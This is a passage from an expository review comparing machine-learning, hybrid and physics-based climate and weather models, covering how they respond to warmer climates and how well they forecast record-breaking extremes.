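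These tests checked each prediction separately. In a running climate model, the network's output changes the atmosphere, which becomes its next input, so errors can build up until the simulation crashes. In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks with each of four sets of inputs, then ran every network inside a climate model for a year, in a climate 4 K warmer than the one it had trained on.

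| Inputs | Runs that lasted the full year |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus the previous step's heating and moistening | 14% |

Using relative humidity nearly tripled the share of runs that finished, but most still crashed. Lin and colleagues conclude that such choices help but do not replace training on several simulated climates. They did not transform temperature or latent heat flux, so the full method might have done better. The separate tests were also a poor guide to stability. The inputs in the third row gave larger errors than relative humidity alone on single predictions in the warm climate, yet more of the runs that used them lasted the year.

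### Learning the transformation from data

Finding good transformations by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) presents a method that learns them. An encoder turns the temperature and moisture at each height into three numbers, and a decoder estimates the original values from these. Both train on inputs from a control climate and one 4 K warmer. A penalty makes two of the three numbers have similar distributions in both climates. To calculate it, the program sorts the values from each climate, pairs them in order and averages the differences. For example, the values 1, 2 and 4 in one climate and 2, 3 and 6 in the other have differences of 1, 1 and 2, so the penalty is 1.33. The third number is exempt because the decoder needs some information that differs between climates.

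A further network predicts the small-scale processes from the two aligned numbers. It trains on correct answers from the control climate only. Liu and O'Gorman measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average:

| Inputs | Control climate | 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

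CERA was the most accurate, but only it had unlabelled inputs from the warmer climate. For the real future, such inputs would have to come from a climate model or from observations adjusted for warming. The physical formulas need no such data, and their results varied least between training runs.

### A hybrid atmosphere and a learned one

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid model of the whole atmosphere. A conventional solver, the dynamical core, calculates large-scale winds, temperature and pressure from the equations of fluid motion. A neural network estimates the effects of clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes, one column of air at a time. At each time step, the model adds the two sets of changes together to update the atmosphere.

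In earlier hybrids, researchers usually trained the network separately and then inserted it into the climate model, which risked the instability that Lin and colleagues found. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a solver that supports automatic differentiation, as the differentiable river models do. They could therefore train the network on forecasts of up to five days that it made together with the solver, so it learned to correct errors that arise when the two are combined.

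ACE2, by Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), uses a network with 450 million weights instead of equations of motion to advance the entire atmosphere six hours at a time. A correction at each step builds in some physics by conserving dry air and balancing the moisture budget. The main versions of both models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. Both need sea surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs, and ACE2 also receives the carbon dioxide concentration.

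Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator*, compared ACE2 and NeuralGCM on regional trends from 1981 to 2014. ACE2 generally matched or beat NeuralGCM, for instance on how warming varied with height in the northern mid-latitudes. This surprised the team, who would have expected NeuralGCM's dynamical core to help there. But most of those years were in both models' training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either would perform in a warmer climate.

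A harder test raises sea surface temperatures everywhere by the same amount. In physics-based models, the air over the ocean then warms by about as much, and the air over land warms more. When the seas warmed by 4 K, ACE2 predicted only slight warming over the ocean and cooling over land. In Kochkov's tests, NeuralGCM responded plausibly to warming of 1 and 2 K, but its response to 4 K differed from what physics would lead us to expect.

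Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, repeated the test with a later version of NeuralGCM and several runs per experiment. NeuralGCM's global average temperature and precipitation, and its large-scale winds in the lower atmosphere, responded much like those of conventional models, but its warming higher up and the response of its stratospheric winds differed. The dynamical core applies the same equations in any climate, but the network that represents the effects of clouds and radiation has to extrapolate to warmer ones.

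### Eight models in the same experiment

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes eight models from six research groups in the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Each group was to train its models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The groups also ran the simulation with the sea surface 2 K and 4 K warmer. The table combines two versions each of NeuralGCM and ArchesWeather.

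| Model | Dynamical core? | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | yes | mostly captured | fairly close to a conventional model |
| DLESyM | no | mostly captured | fairly close to a conventional model |
| ArchesWeather | no | mostly captured | warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1 | no | too little | too little over sea, cooling over land |
| cBottle | no | too little | too little over sea, cooling over land |
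| MD-1.5 | no | too little | too little over sea, cooling over land |

Most of the eight models reproduced the average historical climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, the conventional model in the comparison, though GFDL-CM4 was at a disadvantage because it had not been tuned to ERA5. But a good match with the past evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible response to warming. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) likewise calls historical performance a necessary but insufficient test.

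DLESyM's success has two caveats. Its training data ran until mid-2016 and so included the first year and a half of the test period. It also needs a sea temperature at every point on the map, including on land, where it fills in values from the nearest seas. When the experimenters added 4 K to the seas, these land values rose by 4 K too. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 filled the land with constants that did not rise, which may have held back their warming there. The filling method can't fully explain the differences between models, because ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM don't fill in land values and still gave very different results from each other.

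Learned weather models can forecast temperatures typical of a past climate, even only a few days ahead. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that two such models, FourCastNet and Pangu, predicted temperatures that were too low over most land areas in the winters from 2020 to 2025. In the eastern United States, their forecasts most resembled temperatures from 20 to 25 years earlier.

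### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP did not allow carbon dioxide concentration as an input. The concentration has risen so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events, such as a strong El Niño, occurred. An earlier ACE2 model that received the concentration reproduced the historical warming, and Henn and colleagues think ACE2.1 probably failed to do so because this input was removed.

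The underlying problem is that the seas and carbon dioxide rose together. Suppose that in the training data, every 100 parts per million of extra carbon dioxide came with 1 K of warming in both the sea and the air. If $S$ is the rise in sea temperature and $C$ the rise in carbon dioxide, then the formulas

$$\Delta T = S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta T = C/100$$

fit the air temperature equally well. If the seas now warm by 4 K while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first formula predicts 4 K of warming and the second predicts none.

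Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, found this confusion in a version of ACE2 that imitates a physics-based model called SHiELD. When they held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let the seas warm as observed, the air warmed by about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, much less than in SHiELD. They then ran SHiELD with seas that warmed by 1 K a year and carbon dioxide that jumped to a random level every 30 days. They trained a new ACE on a mixture of these and older simulations, using about a quarter fewer samples than for its predecessors. With the seas 4 K warmer, its pattern of warming differed from SHiELD's by an average of only 0.22 K.

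Clark and colleagues also tried constraining the model to conserve total energy, which made no robust difference in the 4 K test. Without the new data, the constraint helped slow an unrealistically fast response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but not enough. With the new data, the model approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. However, in one of four 1,000-year runs, the stratosphere changed abruptly in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K within about eight years.

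Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, looked for a remedy that needs only historical data. At each training step, they hid up to 20 of the model's inputs at random so that it could not rely too heavily on any one. They also subtracted the global average surface temperature from every temperature field and gave it to the network as a separate input. Beucler's team had tried and rejected a similar, simpler transformation, but here the network still receives the average. Both the masked and unmasked models used this subtraction, and masking reduced the error in the 2015–2024 temperature trend from −0.28 to −0.18 K per decade. The masked model still warmed too slowly, and its total atmospheric moisture drifted further from the observed record.

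### How much physics a model needs

The AIMIP results suggest that a model can respond reasonably to warming without a dynamical core, since DLESyM did. They can't show how much the core helps NeuralGCM, because it was the only hybrid and differed from the other models in many ways. A cleaner test would train the same network with and without a core, on output from a conventional model whose response to warming is known.

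Conservation laws on their own seem to help little. ACE2 balanced its moisture budget and still predicted that land would cool when the seas warmed, because a balanced budget is compatible with many wrong climates. Hydrologists likewise found that conserving water did not improve predictions of unusually large floods. Relative humidity is more useful because it describes how a quantity scales with temperature. Clark's simulations also contain this kind of information, as examples instead of a formula. The new ACE therefore still depends on physics, through the simulator that produced its training data.

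Learned models can also make errors when little extrapolation is needed. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested learned ocean models on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. The Earth's orbit was different then, which changed the seasons, but at most 0.01 per cent of the temperature and salinity values in any region fell outside the training range. The models reproduced the pattern of change near the surface but underestimated its size, and they missed slow changes in the deep ocean. Training them to a lower average error did not reliably improve their predictions of these changes.

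Simulated warm climates are currently the most dependable training data for a large shift in climate, but a network trained on them also learns the simulator's mistakes, including those in its treatment of clouds, which many researchers hoped machine learning would improve. Observations could correct some of these mistakes, but they don't include a climate 4 K warmer than today's. A model trained only on observations therefore needs something else to help it extrapolate, such as equations or rescaled inputs. For now, researchers can check its response to strong warming only against the simulators they want to improve on.

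## Forecasting record-breaking weather

A common argument for adding physics to a learned model is that a network trained only on past data will fail when the weather goes beyond anything in those data. Nobody can yet check a forecast for a climate 4 K warmer, but the weather breaks records every year, so forecasters can test the argument on real events. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Sebastian Engelke, a statistician at the University of Geneva, says that neural networks struggle outside the range of their training data, while physics-based forecasts rest on laws that still hold in conditions nobody has observed.

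Most of the tests compare learned models with conventional physics-based ones. The two kinds of model differ in much more than their physics, so the tests can show whether learned models fail on record-breaking weather, but not how much adding background knowledge to them would help.

### Physics ahead on heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES solves the equations of atmospheric motion, while the learned models contain no such equations and are trained on ERA5, the same reconstruction of past weather used to train NeuralGCM and ACE2.

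A temperature or wind speed counted as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. On a grid of cells about 28 km wide, the land surface had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), with the largest advantage at short lead times. The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the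 old record was broken, as if the predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

Such a comparison also needs a reference for the actual weather. Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 for the learned models. For HRES they used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current atmosphere from which HRES starts. When they scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis too, HRES still performed better, although the change of reference raised the number of wind records from 53,345 to 338,235.

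### Why an average misses extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the two kinds of forecast were answers to different questions. Learned models that give a single forecast usually train on squared error. If the temperature $Y$ is still uncertain, a forecast $c$ has an expected squared error of

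$$\mathbb{E}(Y-c)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (c-\mathbb{E}Y)^2,$$

which is smallest when $c$ is the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of 34°C in three days and a 20 per cent chance of 40°C, and the old record is 38°C. The mean is 35.2°C.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Typical error when it reaches 40°C | Predicts a record? |
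|---|---|---|---|
| Always 34°C | 7.2 | 6.0°C | never |
| Always 35.2°C (the mean) | 5.8 | 4.8°C | never |
| One outcome drawn at random | 11.5 | 5.4°C | one time in five |
| Always 40°C | 28.8 | 0°C | always |

Training on squared error produces the result in the second row. The network might learn the exact probability of a record and still never predict one. The last row shows the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the days that turned out extreme rewards a forecaster who always predicts extremes.

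The objection explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but it explains their larger errors less convincingly. In the example, the randomly drawn outcome underestimates the records by the same amount on average as the mean does, and its typical error is larger even on the record days. If HRES were just such a random draw, its errors on those days should have been larger than the learned models' errors. It probably had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or a tendency to predict extremes more often.

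Zhang and colleagues checked for the second possibility. They repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still had smaller errors. They also shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various amounts, which should help a model whose only fault is muted extremes. HRES still raised fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught. Unlike a proper probability forecast, however, the shifts did not allow for some days being harder to predict than others.

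### Ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Forecasters normally express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe a different possible course of the weather. Newer learned models produce ensembles too. One of them, WeatherNext 2, trains on the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $y$ is the observed value and $X$ and $X'$ are two randomly chosen members of the ensemble. The first term rewards members close to the observation, and the second prevents them from all being the same. In the example, an ensemble with a fifth of its members at 40°C has an average score of 0.96, while the mean on its own has 1.92 (lower is better). This training therefore gives the network a reason to keep the record in its forecast.

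Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of the earlier model GenCast, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs. They used temperatures over land in 2022 and defined records much as Zhang and colleagues had, but also matched the hour of the day. Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). In the example, where a record has a 20 per cent chance of occurring, predicting that probability gives an average score of 0.16, which is 20 per cent better than the 0.20 from ruling the record out.

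The next table gives the results for heat records, measured against ECMWF's operational analysis. The shares of records hotter than every ensemble member cover lead times from 12 to 120 hours, and the other figures are for 72 hours.

| Ensemble | Brier score compared with the physics ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% | 0.97 |
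| WeatherGen | 21% better | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% better | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |

This is the opposite of Zhang's result. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the observed temperature was higher than in any of the physics-based runs started just 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

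Much of this failure came from simple errors in the physics ensemble, whose runs had a biased average and too narrow a spread. Wessel and colleagues adjusted both with a standard statistical correction, fitted separately for each place to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it predicted too many records.

The size of the lead, and sometimes which forecast is better, depends on the reference data. The operational analysis has 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, and the learned ensembles did better at 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was still ahead, by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours.

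The evaluation covers only one year of heat records and does not test cold, wind or rain, among other things. ECMWF has also made the grid of its ensemble finer since 2022. The learned models had extra training on operational analyses, so their training data may already have included some temperatures that count as records against the years up to 2017. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that learned models extrapolate poorly, but they conclude that any such weakness did not make the models' probability forecasts worse than those of the physics ensemble. *Beyond the record* (2026), another evaluation of learned ensembles, also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

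Learned ensembles still forecast the strength of tropical cyclones poorly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. It predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms scored. But the strongest winds it forecast were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while those of the physics ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference.

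Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and found that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models. The review excludes preprints, and almost all of its evidence on record-breaking weather comes from learned models that give a single forecast and are trained on squared error, so it can't settle the dispute about ensembles.

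### New to one place or new everywhere

Both studies of records define them locally. A temperature of 30°C may be a record for April in one town but normal there in July, or in April a few hundred kilometres to the south. A learned model trains on data from the whole globe and the whole year, so most of these records were probably within the range of temperatures in its training data.

Researchers can test how a model handles values that occur nowhere in its training data by removing the extremes from that data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet. Storms are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, so they deleted every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the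 three strongest classes. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

The model trained on all the data predicted these storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this model predicted that the storm would weaken. Deleting the same number of samples without strong cyclones did no harm, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem, since all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather.

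Sun and colleagues also trained versions after removing strong storms from the data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These versions had some success forecasting Category 5 storms in the ocean whose strong storms had been removed. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not make up for missing tropical ones, even though many had equally low pressures. These storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of condensing water vapour, so their wind and pressure are related differently.

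On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport had 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier's *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the region around Dubai had 60 mm in 12 hours. The most rain there in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast predicted 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

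During the training period, similar types of storms had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. GraphCast probably learned from those storms, which Sun and colleagues call "translocation", rather than extrapolating from weaker storms nearby. This has not been proven, because they did not retrain GraphCast without those storms, which would have been very expensive. Translocation also does not explain the performance of FuXi, which had trained on the same data.

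| Test | New to the place | New everywhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai, GraphCast | yes | no | 55 of 60 mm |
| Dubai, FuXi | yes | no | less than 33 of 60 mm |
| Category 5 storms, strong storms removed from one ocean | yes | no | some skill |
| Category 5 storms, strong storms removed everywhere | yes | yes | failure |

GraphCast did worse on the five heaviest rainstorms of this type in the hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each with over 90 mm in 12 hours. Such amounts are rare in the training data, and a few examples from somewhere in the world are not always enough for an accurate forecast.

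### Adding physics to a learned model

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding physics to the learned model. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, though on ordinary weather. They trained two versions of FuXi, one of which corrects its output at every step so that the atmosphere as a whole conserves dry air, water and energy. Suppose evaporation and the change in the air's moisture imply 100 units of rain worldwide, but the network predicts 105. The correction multiplies the rain in every cell by 100/105. It makes similar adjustments to moisture to conserve dry air, and to temperature to conserve energy.

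The corrections came close to a hard constraint. They cut the error in the energy budget from about $10^{16}$ watts to $10^{9}$, and rounding kept it from reaching zero. Forecasts of pressure, wind and temperature also improved, mostly from the fourth day on. Rainfall improved most clearly, as the corrected version mostly avoided the drizzle that plain FuXi predicted over deserts and the South Pole. Plain FuXi's rainfall score was about 20 per cent worse than HRES's for one- and two-day forecasts. The corrected version scored only slightly worse than HRES up to the third day, and 5 to 7 per cent better at longer lead times.

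The conservation laws made little difference to the pattern of heavy rain, which both versions predicted about equally well. One would expect this from a rule about global totals, because forecasting one city 5°C too cool hardly changes the atmosphere's total energy, and a tiny adjustment elsewhere makes up for it. Conserving water did not help the river models with extreme floods either.

A rule about the storm itself might seem more promising. In a tropical cyclone, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre roughly balances the forces that push the circling air outwards:

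$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV .$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's storms violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre. But the version trained on all the data violated it about as badly as the version trained without strong storms, and still predicted Category 5 storms much better. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough, and blame the missing examples of strong storms. They suggest simulating very strong storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data.

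Models that combine physics and learning have had mixed results so far. Wessel and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM, the hybrid that responded fairly well to warmer seas, on 2020 air temperatures about 1.5 km up. It beat the physics ensemble at most thresholds, but the difference was not significant for records. Messori's review describes a more encouraging case, the flooding in northern China in July 2023. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the weather at the edges of its map, but only 3 days ahead when a conventional global model did. Messori and colleagues describe physical constraints as a largely untested way to improve forecasts of events outside the training data.

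### The physics that learned models already have

Even a model without any equations does not learn from observations alone. To produce ERA5, ECMWF runs a physics-based model and repeatedly corrects it with measurements. If the model gives 20°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 1°C, weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives

$$\frac{20/4 + 22/1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 21.6\text{°C}.$$

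Where there are no measurements nearby, ERA5's estimates depend mostly on a physics-based model, so a network trained on ERA5 learns from partly simulated data. The network is still not an informed model by the definition in the 2019 survey of informed machine learning, because its training does not explicitly include the physics.

The network may not learn all the physics in its data. Cyclones in ERA5 obey the balance between wind and pressure, but those in FourCastNet's forecasts don't. The network can also learn the faults of the data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and FGN's winds were still close to ERA5's after further training on analyses with stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused FGN's low winds.

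The networks also rely on physics for their starting conditions. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen start each forecast from ECMWF's analysis, which combines the latest observations with a short physics-based forecast. If a heatwave is already building, the network receives a physically consistent description of it and has to predict only how it develops. Researchers have begun building models that forecast directly from observations. Until those are good enough, the learned ensembles that beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in 2022 need ECMWF to run its physics-based model.
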